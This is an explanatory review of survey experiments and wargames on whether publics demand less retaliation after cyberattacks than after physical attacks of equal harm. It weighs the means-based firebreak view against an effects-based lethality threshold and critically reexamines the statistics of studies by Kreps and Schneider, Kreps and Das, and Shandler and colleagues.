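# Public Demand for Retaliation After Cyberattacks and After Lethal Physical Attacks

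## What the studies compare and how they measure demand for retaliation

Demand for retaliation is the amount of force that a country's public wants its government to use against an attacker. Political scientists measure it mainly with survey experiments. They also run wargames, in which players act as decision-makers in a simulated crisis. Suppose an attacker destroys the computers in an empty building, using either malware (hostile software) sent through a network or an armed drone. No one dies in either case. Researchers want to know how much force the victim's public would want in return, and whether it would want less if the weapon was malware.

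Elected leaders have reasons to heed public demand for retaliation after cyberattacks and after lethal physical attacks. This demand is also relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states would threaten sabotage to deter one another's bids for AI dominance.

A cyberattack is an attack through computer networks, whatever its effects. A physical attack, which much of the literature calls "kinetic", uses bombs, missiles, drones, arson or other direct force. Earlier surveys had found the public less willing to retaliate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) says the reason was unclear, describes two existing explanations and adds a third. The means-based view is that the type of weapon affects demand for retaliation even when the damage is equal. The effects-based view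 is that demand depends on the harm done, above all on deaths. The covertness view, which the paper adds, is that demand depends mainly on how certain people are about who attacked and how soon they become certain. Identifying the attacker with a stated degree of certainty is called attribution.

### Four kinds of attack

An attack can come by either means, and it can kill or not. That gives four combinations.

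| | Cyberattack | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Kills people** | Malware derails a passenger train | A bomb on the track derails a passenger train |
| **Kills no one** | Malware ruins the computers in an empty building | A drone ruins the computers in an empty building |

Each row compares different weapons at the same death toll, and each column compares different death tolls from the same weapon. Because cyberattacks have so rarely killed anyone, everyday comparisons tend to be diagonal, between malware that kills no one and a bomb that kills many. A difference between those two cells could come from the weapon, the deaths or both, and no amount of data on those cells alone can separate the two effects.

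The four cells also let researchers test whether the effect of the weapon depends on whether the attack kills. This effect is average support for retaliation after a physical attack minus average support after a cyberattack, and researchers can calculate it separately for lethal and nonlethal attacks. If the weapon matters equally in both cases, the two differences will be about the same. If the difference is large for nonlethal attacks and close to zero for lethal ones, there is a lethality threshold, a point at which deaths make a cyberattack provoke as much demand for retaliation as a physical attack.

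Most studies fill only some of the cells. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans only about cyberattacks, so their results cover the left-hand column. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, compared cyberattacks with armed attacks, but every version of their scenario had casualties among four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* compares attacks without deaths. It reports a survey taken after Russian hackers got into American networks through software from the company SolarWinds. In the survey, 42 percent of Americans preferred offensive retaliation for the hack, while more than two thirds preferred it for a hypothetical Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" that ended in the theft of personal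 data. The comparison is loose because only the hack had actually happened.

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compares cyber and physical attacks in both lethal and non-lethal versions. In the lethal versions, a train derails, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Even this design does not include an attack that destroys property or data without killing or injuring anyone.

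### How the experiments and games work

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of one scenario, give each respondent a version at random, and ask everyone the same questions. Shandler and colleagues ran one with 1,848 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Four groups each watched a mock television news report about a different attack, and a fifth group watched nothing. Within each country, the clips had the same presenter and production. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in age, politics and temperament, so differences in their answers should come from the attack in the clip.

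This design provides strong evidence that one version raised support relative to another, but much weaker evidence of how many people in the country would want a missile strike. This is because the respondents came from online panels, answered in one sitting, and had not heard politicians argue about the evidence for a week.

Respondents also fill in details that a scenario leaves out. In Shandler and colleagues' experiment, the group that watched no video wanted as much retaliation as the groups that saw conventional or fatal attacks. The researchers had not expected this, so they ran a follow-up with 737 people and found that respondents without a video had been picturing an attack with many deaths. When Sukin and Hedgecock described an insurgent group without naming a sponsor, 58 percent of respondents guessed that a state backed it. Such assumptions can distort comparisons of weapons,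 because a respondent who reads "cyberattack" may assume less damage, or a less certain culprit, than one who reads "missile", even where the researcher meant to hold both constant.

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) uses one to test which weapons Americans would accept in a US strike on a munitions factory. The study is about launching strikes rather than retaliating for them, but it illustrates the method clearly. A computer randomly chose four features of each strike, from 72 possible combinations: the target country (China or Russia), the weapon (six types, from cyber to nuclear), the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each of 1,046 adults saw ten pairs of strikes, rated both strikes in a pair from 1 to 5, and then picked the one they preferred, which produced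 20,920 ratings.

Researchers can estimate the effect of the weapon without showing any respondent all 72 combinations. They compare the average rating of all cyber strikes with that of all conventional strikes. The other features vary at random within both sets, so they balance out. This difference is called an average marginal component effect, the average change in support when one feature changes and the rest vary as the design allows. Researchers can use these effects to rank the features. In this case, deaths mattered most, but the type of weapon still affected support when deaths and success were equal.

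Random draws can produce a cyber strike that kills "a massive amount" of people, which few respondents will find easy to picture. Respondents must also pick one of two strikes, so they may choose one they don't approve of. In that experiment, they chose nuclear strikes in 32.7 percent of the pairings where one appeared, even though on average they "somewhat disapproved" of using nuclear weapons at all.

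Wargames give up some control in exchange for realism. Players receive a crisis, take roles such as minister or general, and argue until they settle on a course of action. Organizers can give some players a different crisis or different weapons and compare what they do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a game of this kind with 580 players, run as a "quasi-experiment", meaning a comparison between conditions without the full control of a randomized trial. A game can show how people reason together, what they fear and which options they never discuss. It is a poor way to estimate percentages, because players usually decide in teams, which leaves far fewer separate decisions than players, and because they know that no one will die of their mistakes.

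Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list datasets of real cyber incidents and studies of single campaigns, including Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. These records are evidence of what governments did rather than what their publics wanted. They also can't show how the response to Stuxnet would have differed if the attackers had used a bomb instead.

### The menu of responses

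Researchers usually present people with specific responses rather than asking whether they want "retaliation" in general. A common set has four options: gathering more information before acting, imposing economic sanctions, launching a cyberattack in return, or carrying out airstrikes. Responding to a cyberattack with a cyberattack is called retaliation in kind.

The measured demand for retaliation depends heavily on which responses the researcher counts as retaliation. In the SolarWinds survey, 42 percent preferred offensive retaliation by cyber or physical means, 42 percent preferred sanctions, 9 percent wanted a public denunciation and 6 percent wanted no response. A researcher who counts sanctions as retaliation can therefore report 84 percent support instead of 42 percent. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that polls Americans on foreign policy, reports that the public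 seems to support most responses to cyberattacks short of conventional war.

Whether a cyberattack appears to raise or lower demand for retaliation, compared with an armed attack, can depend on which response a study measures. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to choose one of eight responses: kinetic operations, cyber operations or sanctions, each against either a state or insurgents, denouncing the attack, or doing nothing. Cadets who had read about a cyberattack were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber operation than those who had read about an armed attack, and about 8 points less likely to choose a kinetic strike on a state. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups on whether to use military means of any sort.

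Escalation is a further complication because it depends on the initial attack as well as the response. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a reply as escalation if it moved from cyber to kinetic means, or from a proxy group to the state behind it. By that count, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Part of the gap comes from the list of possible responses, in which the most severe option is a kinetic strike on a state. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army therefore could not escalate.

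To account for this problem, the researchers compared the cadets' answers with what random picking would produce. After a cyberattack by an Iranian-sponsored group, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected from random picking. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with an expected 29 percent. Cadets were therefore still more inclined to escalate after the cyberattack, but comparing 40.7 with 5.0 exaggerates the difference. Their responses to cyberattacks were also milder overall, because a response can be more severe than a low-level attack and still be fairly mild.

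### Percentage points and scale points

Results come in two units that readers easily confuse. A percentage-point change is a change in the share of people who choose or support something. If 42 percent want offensive retaliation after a hack and 67 percent want it after a burglary, the difference is 25 percentage points, or 25 more people in every hundred. (It is also a rise of about 60 percent, which is why the word "point" matters.)

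Shandler and colleagues used a scale instead. Respondents rated their support for four responses (cyber or missile strikes, on military or civilian targets) from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. They dropped two other items, on sanctions and diplomacy, which did not correlate with the strike items. Across the three countries combined, people who saw the non-lethal cyberattack scored about 0.4 points lower than the comparison group.

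A shift of 0.4 points cannot be converted into a percentage of supporters without more information. It could mean that 40 people in a hundred each dropped by one point, or that 8 in a hundred dropped from 6 to 1 and the rest did not change. The shift is better judged against political attitudes in the same experiment, where each step to the right on a seven-step scale went with 0.2 to 0.3 points more support for retaliation. The effect of the attack was therefore about as large as one or two steps on that scale, which is noticeable but not large. A combined score can also hide opposite changes, such as a fall in support for missile strikes and a rise in support for cyber strikes.

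One advantage of scales over yes-or-no questions is that they don't impose a sharp cutoff. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* quotes Leal and Musgrave's finding that support for harsher responses rises gradually as people judge an attack to be more severe, with no clear line between severe and less severe attacks.

### The political threshold and the legal one

Public demand for retaliation is a separate question from whether retaliation is lawful. Harold Koh (2012), then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in his speech *International Law in Cyberspace* that cyber activities that proximately cause "death, injury, or significant destruction" would likely count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter. The legal scholar Schmitt (2012) pointed out that the speech can be taken as the US government's view because government agencies had cleared it beforehand.

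Because Koh's wording uses "or", destruction alone may count as a use of force, so malware that ruins a building full of computers could qualify even if nobody is hurt. Koh said that lawyers must also weigh the context, the attacker, the target and its location, the effects and the intent. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area and air traffic control failures that crash planes, all of which would probably kill people. Allison and colleagues describe the law as still contested, but report a general consensus that a cyber operation must have physical effects to create a right of self-defense.

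States also disagree about when a use of force permits a forcible reply. Many hold that only an "armed attack", a graver category, does. The United States holds that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force. The reply must be necessary and proportionate, but it need not use the same means, so a government could in principle lawfully respond to a cyberattack with missiles.

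The political threshold for retaliation can be higher or lower than the legal threshold for using force. Lawyers might find that a ruined building justifies force when few voters want any. More than two thirds of Americans in the SolarWinds survey wanted offensive retaliation when they imagined thieves stealing personal data in person, even though such theft causes no death, injury or destruction.

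## The view that the means of attack decides

According to the means-based view, public support for retaliation depends on how an attack is carried out, even when the harm is similar. The best-known version comes from the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who argued in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019 that there is a firebreak between cyberattacks and other attacks. The term, borrowed from the cleared strips that slow the spread of forest fires, refers here to a line between types of weapon that people are reluctant to cross when they respond. If such a line lies between malware and bombs, the public would be less willing to bomb in response to a cyberattack than to an air raid that did the same harm.

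### Why the same damage might provoke a different response

Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, begin with the simpler idea that the firebreak argument rejects. If an adversary sabotages a dam and causes a severe flood, the victim bears the same costs whether the adversary used malware or explosives. On this view, the victim should choose whichever response works best, by any means. The United States has planned this way before. During the Cold War it relied partly on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet conventional attack, and although it has no biological weapons, it has kept the option of a nuclear response to their use.

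Farrell and Glaser consider this logic too sparse because states also pay attention to "saliencies", conspicuous differences that can serve as stopping points even if the damage is the same on either side. If both states see cyber and physical attacks as different in kind, then missiles fired in reply to malware can look like escalation even when they do no more damage than the malware. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists the nuclear threshold and the taboo on chemical and biological weapons as existing lines of this kind. She contrasts them with lines based on effects, such as harm to civilians or the invasion of a country.

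A saliency can also separate types of harm. Farrell and Glaser give the example of economic damage and equally costly physical damage. That line would separate malware that empties bank accounts from malware that burns out generators, whereas a firebreak based only on means would group them together.

### Kreps and Schneider's experiment

Kreps and Schneider described their experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication, when people in Washington expected the first Trump administration to threaten nuclear retaliation for major cyberattacks on infrastructure. They wanted to know whether Americans would support such a threat. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each participant read about a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure. The attacks also varied in severity, and the more serious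 versions included heavy financial costs, many casualties, or radiation and fallout.

When a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes. The figure was 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one.

This is a demanding test of the means-based view, because thousands of deaths might be expected to matter more to respondents than how the attacker caused them. Support for airstrikes was 13 percentage points lower after the cyberattack than after the conventional attack, a drop of about a quarter. If the death toll alone determined support, the three figures would be about the same. Kreps and Schneider report that respondents were also less willing in general to retaliate for cyberattacks than for other attacks with the same kind of consequences.

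The size of the gap is uncertain. Three means of attack at two or more levels of severity make at least six versions, so on average no more than about 180 people read each one. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a 13-point difference is about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be small or over 20 points. The cyberattack is also less comparable to the nuclear attack than to the conventional one, since radiation is a harm that malware and ordinary bombs don't normally cause.

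Support for airstrikes is also an imperfect measure of demand for retaliation, because airstrikes answer an air attack in kind but not a cyberattack. Respondents might have been just as angry about the hack but thought that bombs were the wrong reply. If so, they should have been keen to hack back. But *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported that in many cases respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike. That suggests the cyberattack provoked less demand for retaliation overall, as well as less demand for bombing.

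Even so, "firebreak" is a strong word for what the experiment found, because support for retaliation was lower after a cyberattack but did not disappear. Four in ten respondents were willing to bomb another country over a cyberattack, and only slightly more than half were after a conventional attack that killed thousands.

The percentages all come from versions with thousands of deaths. Kreps and Schneider's *Good Authority* account gives no figures for attacks that kill no one, which are the most relevant to sabotage of property, and the 13-point gap cannot be assumed to apply to them. If hardly anyone wants airstrikes after a bomb wrecks an empty building, support for airstrikes after a cyberattack cannot be much lower, so the gap would be small. It could still be large for milder responses. The type of damage a cyberattack causes may also matter. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* says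 earlier research had found that cyberattacks must cause physical destruction to trigger strong public support for military retaliation. The public may therefore react differently to ruined machines than to stolen data.

### What a firebreak would do to deterrence

Public reluctance to retaliate after a cyberattack makes escalation less likely but also makes threats less believable. Kreps and Schneider doubted that adversaries would take a nuclear threat seriously if most Americans thought carrying it out would be excessive. They wrote, in a passage Marks quotes from the published paper, that deterrence depends on "public resolve for overwhelming uses of force", which they found lacking in the cyber domain. Governments have worked around reluctant publics before. During the Cold War, the US government took visible steps to commit itself to defending its allies, although Americans might not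 have wanted to risk an attack on New York to defend Paris.

Schneider's slides describe two thresholds that the United States wants. The lower one keeps its routine cyber operations from provoking violent retaliation, and the higher one deters others from cyberattacks with violent effects on Americans. Schneider asks how the two can coexist. The survey makes that question harder to answer, because the reluctance to retaliate violently that protects the lower threshold persisted in scenarios with thousands of deaths, well above the point where the higher threshold is supposed to lie.

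Later in 2019, in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option*, Schneider argued that the same properties make cyber operations less likely to escalate a conflict and worse at sending a clear warning. They can be hard to detect and attribute, and a target that learns of the weakness they rely on can often fix it.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Kreps and Schneider's experiment varied the means of attack and its severity, so it could test whether the gap exists. It could not test why. They suggested four reasons:

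- **No precedent.** Americans have never seen a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11 and may be unable to imagine how they would feel about one.
- **Doubtful attribution.** It is harder to identify a hacker than to identify whoever launched an airstrike or a nuclear missile.
- **Delayed harm.** If hackers crash a power grid or a water supply, people may die days later.
- **No visible violence.** Without bombs or bullets to see, a cyberattack may be less frightening.

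The researchers did not vary any of these. They let respondents answer in their own words, and concluded from the answers that cyberattacks affected people quite differently from physical attacks. But in their *Good Authority* account, they offer the explanations only as possibilities and do not link specific answers to them. Marks adds that Kreps and Schneider warned that the public would not support a long cyberwar, often because people worried that the United States, which depends more on the internet than its adversaries do, would suffer more from it.

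The means-based view would be weaker if two of the four reasons, doubt about the attacker and delay before the harm, turned out to be the main ones. Cyberattacks often involve doubt and delay, but they don't have to. Investigators can identify a hacker with near certainty, and malware that derails a train can kill at once. If the gap closed in cases like these, doubt or delay would explain it better than the weapon itself. Hedgecock and Sukin note that many surveys that find different attitudes to cyber and physical attacks do not examine the reasons for the difference. They name as an exception a 2021 study by Snider and colleagues, which found that how threatened people felt was an important influence on their support for retaliation.

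The evidence on fear does not fully fit the "no visible violence" explanation. According to *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), the psychological effects of cyber threats may rival those of traditional terrorism, depending on who the attackers and victims are. *Beyond kinetic harm and towards a dynamic conceptualization of cyberterrorism* (2020) reviews newer studies and finds support for this even when no one is hurt, but calls for more research. If hacking already frightens people, the lack of explosions cannot explain the gap in demand for retaliation by leaving them calm.

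But frightened people do not always want revenge. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* describes victims demanding that their government protect them through surveillance and stronger regulation. A cyberattack could therefore cause as much fear as a bombing but less demand for airstrikes, because frightened people want better defenses instead. None of these studies shows that this happened among Kreps and Schneider's respondents.

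Unlike the other explanations, the lack of precedent is temporary. If it explains why people demand less retaliation after cyberattacks than after physical attacks, the gap should shrink after the first mass-casualty hack.

### Which weapons Americans will support using

Another possibility is that people react to the type of weapon itself. They may have a general sense that hacking is mild and poison gas is vile, and apply it even when they know how many people an attack will kill. The most direct evidence for this comes from a conjoint experiment by Allison and colleagues, in which Americans rated imagined US strikes on a munitions factory during a war in which China and Russia were both fighting Japan. Because the strikes were not replies to an attack on the United States, the results are only indirect evidence about retaliation.

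When deaths and the chance of success were equal, respondents favored cyber strikes most, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. On the five-point approval scale, a nuclear strike scored 0.91 points lower than a conventional one, while a strike that killed "a massive amount" of people scored 0.57 points lower than one that killed "some".

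The study's regression results can be combined to estimate approval at each level of deaths. These estimates are for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success:

| Weapon | Kills "some" | Kills "many" | Kills "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | 3.06 | 2.55 | 2.19 |
| **Conventional** | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| **Nuclear** | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

Respondents disliked a nuclear strike that killed "some" people more than a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount", which is hard to explain if people judge attacks only by their effects. Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well either. Respondents disapproved of a chemical strike far more than a conventional one, although nearly the same share expected China to launch a significant counterattack after each (about 88 percent and 87 percent).

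The results are much weaker for the comparison between cyber and conventional strikes. Across all levels of deaths, cyber strikes scored only 0.06 points higher on the approval scale, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Allison and colleagues found a significant preference for cyber when respondents had to choose between two strikes. On the approval scale, cyber had a clear lead, of 0.17 points, only among strikes that killed "some" people, and the lead almost disappeared at higher death tolls. That change narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence at most, but it is what one would expect if people favor hacking because they think of it as bloodless and stop favoring it when they learn that it will kill many people.

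Every strike in the experiment killed someone, so the experiment does not show how large the lead would be if no one died. If the pattern held, the lead would be at least as large as it was for "some" deaths, but that is a guess.

Applying the ranking to retaliation assumes that Americans who see hacking as a mild weapon when their own side uses it would also be less outraged when an enemy uses it against them. That is plausible and fits Kreps and Schneider's result, but people often judge their own side's actions more kindly than an enemy's. Allison and colleagues also caution that the public might care more about effectiveness when the stakes are much higher, such as after an attack on US territory, which is when people would be deciding whether to retaliate.

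### Would the gap survive a real attack?

Using Mechanical Turk is a smaller problem than it may seem. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites research suggesting that data from Prolific, the survey platform that Allison and colleagues used, may be better than data from Mechanical Turk. An unrepresentative sample can still distort the levels of support. In a July 2021 survey reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats*, Republicans were 13 percentage points more likely than Democrats to support airstrikes on military targets in response to cyberattacks. A sample with too few Republicans would probably understate support for airstrikes after every type of attack.

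An unusual sample distorts the gap between types of attack only if overrepresented people react unusually to cyberattacks in particular. Online workers might, perhaps because they know more about computers or because their income depends on the internet. Repeating the experiment with a representative sample would show whether the original sample distorted the gap.

A more serious weakness is that the hack is hypothetical. According to *Wargames as Data* (2023), survey experiments tend to be short and unengaging, people may answer without weighing costs and benefits, and their answers often reflect their ideals more than their real behavior. Those problems affect every version of a scenario, but a deadly hack is also harder to imagine than a bombing. Americans have seen footage of bombed cities and of 9/11, but no one has seen a hack kill thousands of people, so a respondent who reads about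 one may not quite believe it. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from disbelief, which a real attack would quickly remove.

Shandler and colleagues showed respondents television-style news reports of a smaller and more believable attack than the one Kreps and Schneider described. They did not find less support for retaliation when a cyberattack killed people than when a physical attack did. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that realism explains the different results.

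*Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap* (2021) treats the American reaction to a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure as an open question, but suggests that anger is likely. Pearl Harbor and 9/11 united Americans behind punitive action, and German bombing hardened British resistance during the Blitz. In an interview with Texas National Security Review, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider called such comparisons "kind of irresponsible" because they draw attention to worst cases or to events that are unlikely to happen. The comparisons also assume that people would react to a cyberattack much as they did to these physical attacks. Pearl Harbor and 9/11 were sudden, violent and visible, and Kreps and Schneider suggested that the absence of those qualities may soften the response to a hack.

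Cyberattacks that have already endangered lives are weak evidence of how Americans would react to a lethal one. Allison and colleagues mention a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid that left more than 230,000 people without electricity in freezing conditions, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital network that may have indirectly caused casualties. Both took place abroad, and neither caused deaths on anything like the scale in the survey. At home, the US has treated most cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes, Harding (2025) observes in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. It might or might not treat a first lethal attack the same way.

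The answer probably also depends on when the attack comes. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that whether cyber operations calm or inflame a conflict depends on geopolitical conditions. A survey taken in peacetime cannot show how the same people would answer during a crisis, when they might see a hack as the start of a war.

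Schneider's slides list what makes a threshold strong, including treaties that punish violations, agreed definitions and a long record of restraint, such as the decades in which no state has used nuclear weapons. The line between lethal cyber and lethal physical attacks has little of this support. She lists violent cyber operations among those whose position on the escalation ladder is uncertain. No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a hack that killed thousands, and the first to do so will set the precedent.

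## The view that deaths decide

On the effects-based view, the public seems to demand little retaliation for cyberattacks because hardly any have killed anyone. If that is right, a deadly cyberattack would provoke about as much demand for retaliation as a deadly bombing. If the firebreak argument is right, demand would differ between the two even when thousands die.

### Drained bank accounts and nuclear meltdowns

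Sarah Kreps and Debak Das (2017) tested how Americans respond to cyberattacks that kill, two years before the firebreak experiment appeared. As a presidential candidate in August 2016, Hillary Clinton had said that the United States would treat cyberattacks "just like any other attack". Kreps and Das expected the public to share this "notion of equivalence", the idea that the response should match the harm.

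In the experiment, 2,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each read about a cyberattack that intelligence officials blamed on Russia. The scenario had four features with two versions each, making sixteen scenarios. Two features concerned the harm. The hackers either drained money from several of the nation's banks or caused core meltdowns at several nuclear power plants, on a smaller or a larger scale. The smaller theft cost hundreds of Americans $3 billion, and the larger one cost thousands of Americans $30 billion. The smaller meltdown killed hundreds and gave hundreds more radiation sickness, while the larger one killed and sickened thousands. The other two features concerned the evidence against Russia. Respondents then gave their views on four responses: gathering more information, sanctions, a similar cyberattack and airstrikes.

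Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher after a meltdown than after a theft. No other feature had nearly as large an effect on any response. About a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, so support must have been near 17 percent after thefts and 49 percent after meltdowns.

The deaths did not change support for sanctions or for a cyberattack in return. Support for sanctions had little room to rise, because between 76 and 90 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents already supported them. Deaths seem to make airstrikes acceptable to people who would otherwise have supported only milder measures.

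The size of the harm apparently mattered much less than the kind. The much larger attacks raised support for airstrikes by almost 4 points over the smaller ones, an effect that just missed statistical significance. This is roughly what would happen if there were a lethality threshold, with the first deaths changing people's answers a great deal and further deaths much less. But the 4-point figure averages the effects for thefts and meltdowns, so it does not isolate the effect of additional deaths.

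A meltdown also differs from a bank theft in more than the number of deaths. It contaminates land, makes survivors ill, and involves nuclear power, which many people dread regardless of the death toll. Kreps and Das acknowledged the problem, called such differences nearly inevitable in a test of American deaths, and left attacks on infrastructure with few or no deaths to later researchers. A third scenario, in which the reactors melted down after everyone had left the area, would have shown how much of the 32 points came from deaths and how much from radiation and physical destruction.

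Their experiment also included no physical attacks. It shows that people want more force after a deadly hack than after a lucrative one, but the firebreak view predicts that too. Researchers can distinguish the two views only by comparing responses to a deadly hack and an equally deadly bombing.

### Derailments and stolen card details

The experiment with television news reports by Shandler and colleagues makes that comparison. They ran it in October 2018 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, and predicted that both the weapon and the deaths would matter. These are the average scores for the three countries combined, on the scale from 1 to 6 that measures support for cyber and missile strikes:

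| | Cyberattack | Physical attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Derailment, seven deaths** | 3.26 | 3.42 | 0.16 |
| **Theft, no deaths** | 3.02 | 3.23 | 0.21 |

The non-lethal cyberattack drew the least support for retaliation. After adjusting for country, politics, age, gender and similar factors, Shandler and colleagues found that support was 0.393 points lower than for the lethal physical attack, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Support after the lethal cyberattack was only 0.153 points lower than after the physical one. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance.

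They concluded from this that the public reacts to cyberterrorism as it does to conventional terrorism only if the cyberattack kills people. This condition is the lethality threshold. Later researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that the means of attack no longer affects the public's reaction once people die.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than that, because it depends on the gap between cyber and physical attacks shrinking when people die. After the same adjustments, the gap was 0.15 points for the derailments and 0.22 for the thefts. These gaps differ by 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, calculated from the published figures. The results are therefore compatible with a gap that disappears, stays the same or grows when people die. One gap was statistically significant at the usual level and the other narrowly missed it, but that does not establish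 that the two differ.

Shandler and colleagues also pooled their groups to compare weapons regardless of deaths, and outcomes regardless of weapon. Cyberattacks scored 0.187 points lower than physical attacks, and non-lethal attacks scored 0.208 points lower than lethal ones. Both differences were clearly significant and almost the same size. The simplest reading is that the weapon and the outcome each have a modest effect, and that a hack that kills no one draws the weakest response because it involves neither a conventional weapon nor deaths.

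The paper also says that conventional terrorism, unlike cyberterrorism, has no such threshold. But deaths raised demand for retaliation after physical attacks too. The physical theft scored 0.172 points lower than the physical derailment, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

The results by country are more uneven still. The gaps below come from the adjusted figures, and a positive number means that the physical attack drew more support for retaliation:

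| | Gap when seven people die | Gap when no one dies |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| **United Kingdom** | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| **Israel** | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| **All three** | 0.15 | 0.22 |

In the United Kingdom the gap was larger when people died, which is evidence against the threshold. In Israel the gap shrank but was still 0.28 points. It vanished only in the United States, where it was small to begin with. Each group had only about 120 people per country, so these differences between countries are weak evidence. But the gap closed in the combined figures in good part because of the Americans, whose answers hardly depended on what they had watched.

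Shandler and colleagues write that the American answers did not vary compared with the control group, which watched no video. Their table instead shows that no American group differed significantly from the Americans who saw the lethal physical attack. Those who saw the non-lethal cyberattack scored half a point lower than the control group (2.95 against 3.45). The control group is also a poor baseline, because its members had been picturing an attack with many deaths.

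Nationality mattered far more than the type of attack. Israelis averaged about 4 on the scale and Britons about 2.6, while the averages for the most and least provocative attacks differed by 0.4. In the combined sample, even the lethal physical attack produced an average of 3.42, just under the midpoint of 3.5. The average respondent who saw the lethal cyberattack was lukewarm about strikes, although Shandler and colleagues describe lethal cyberterrorism as triggering strong support for retaliation.

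The non-lethal attacks are also a weak test because both were thefts from credit cards that destroyed nothing. A physical attack on a railway headquarters is a stranger way to steal card details than a hack, so respondents may have imagined armed intruders in the physical case and common fraud in the cyber case. The 0.22-point gap may therefore reflect how dangerous people imagined the robbery to be. It is weak evidence of what they would want after hackers or bombers wrecked the same empty building.

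Shandler and colleagues add two real cases as anecdotal support. In 2020 Israel announced that it had stopped a cyberattack, reportedly linked to Iran, that was meant to add chlorine to the water supply. A few years earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that Russian hackers had reached the control rooms of American power plants. Neither government took much public military action in response, and the researchers believe the public would have demanded far more if Iranian or Russian agents had physically entered the sites. They may be right, but neither attack hurt anyone, so the comparison illustrates an effect of the weapon rather than of deaths.

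### Anger as the channel

Shandler and colleagues also examined why exposure to an attack leads people to favor strikes. They expected the reason to be anger, which makes people want to punish someone, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat. They tested this with mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, such as anger, from the part that does not.

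The analysis first estimates how much the attacks raised anger. People who saw either cyberattack scored 0.658 points higher on a six-point anger scale than the control group, and people who saw a physical attack scored 0.910 points higher. The analysis then estimates how support for strikes varies with anger among people who saw the same thing. Each extra point of anger was associated with 0.153 points more support in the cyber analysis and 0.120 points more in the physical one.

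Multiplying the two steps gives the effect that passes through anger:

- Cyberattacks: 0.658 × 0.153 = about 0.100
- Physical attacks: 0.910 × 0.120 = about 0.109

Shandler and colleagues then drew repeated samples from their data to see how much these products might vary by chance. The range was 0.05 to 0.15 for cyberattacks and 0.06 to 0.17 for physical attacks. Anger therefore appears to work in much the same way after both kinds of attack. When the researchers replaced anger with anxiety or perceived threat, neither explained the link.

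The products are small, and support for retaliation did not increase overall. People who saw a cyberattack wanted less retaliation than the control group. The total effect was −0.309, made up of 0.100 that passes through anger and −0.410 that does not. For physical attacks the total was −0.115, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper says anger accounts for a substantial part of the "increased support" after an attack, but support increased only along the path through anger. The negative part probably comes from the control group again. Its members were calm because they had watched nothing, but they were answering questions about a deadlier attack than the ones in the clips.

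The evidence for the second step is also weaker than the evidence for the first. Participants were assigned clips at random, so the clips must have caused the difference in anger. But because anger itself was not randomly assigned, it could go together with support for strikes even if neither caused the other. Some people may both anger easily and favor military force, for example. Shandler and colleagues calculated that a hidden trait of this kind would need an implausibly large effect to erase the result.

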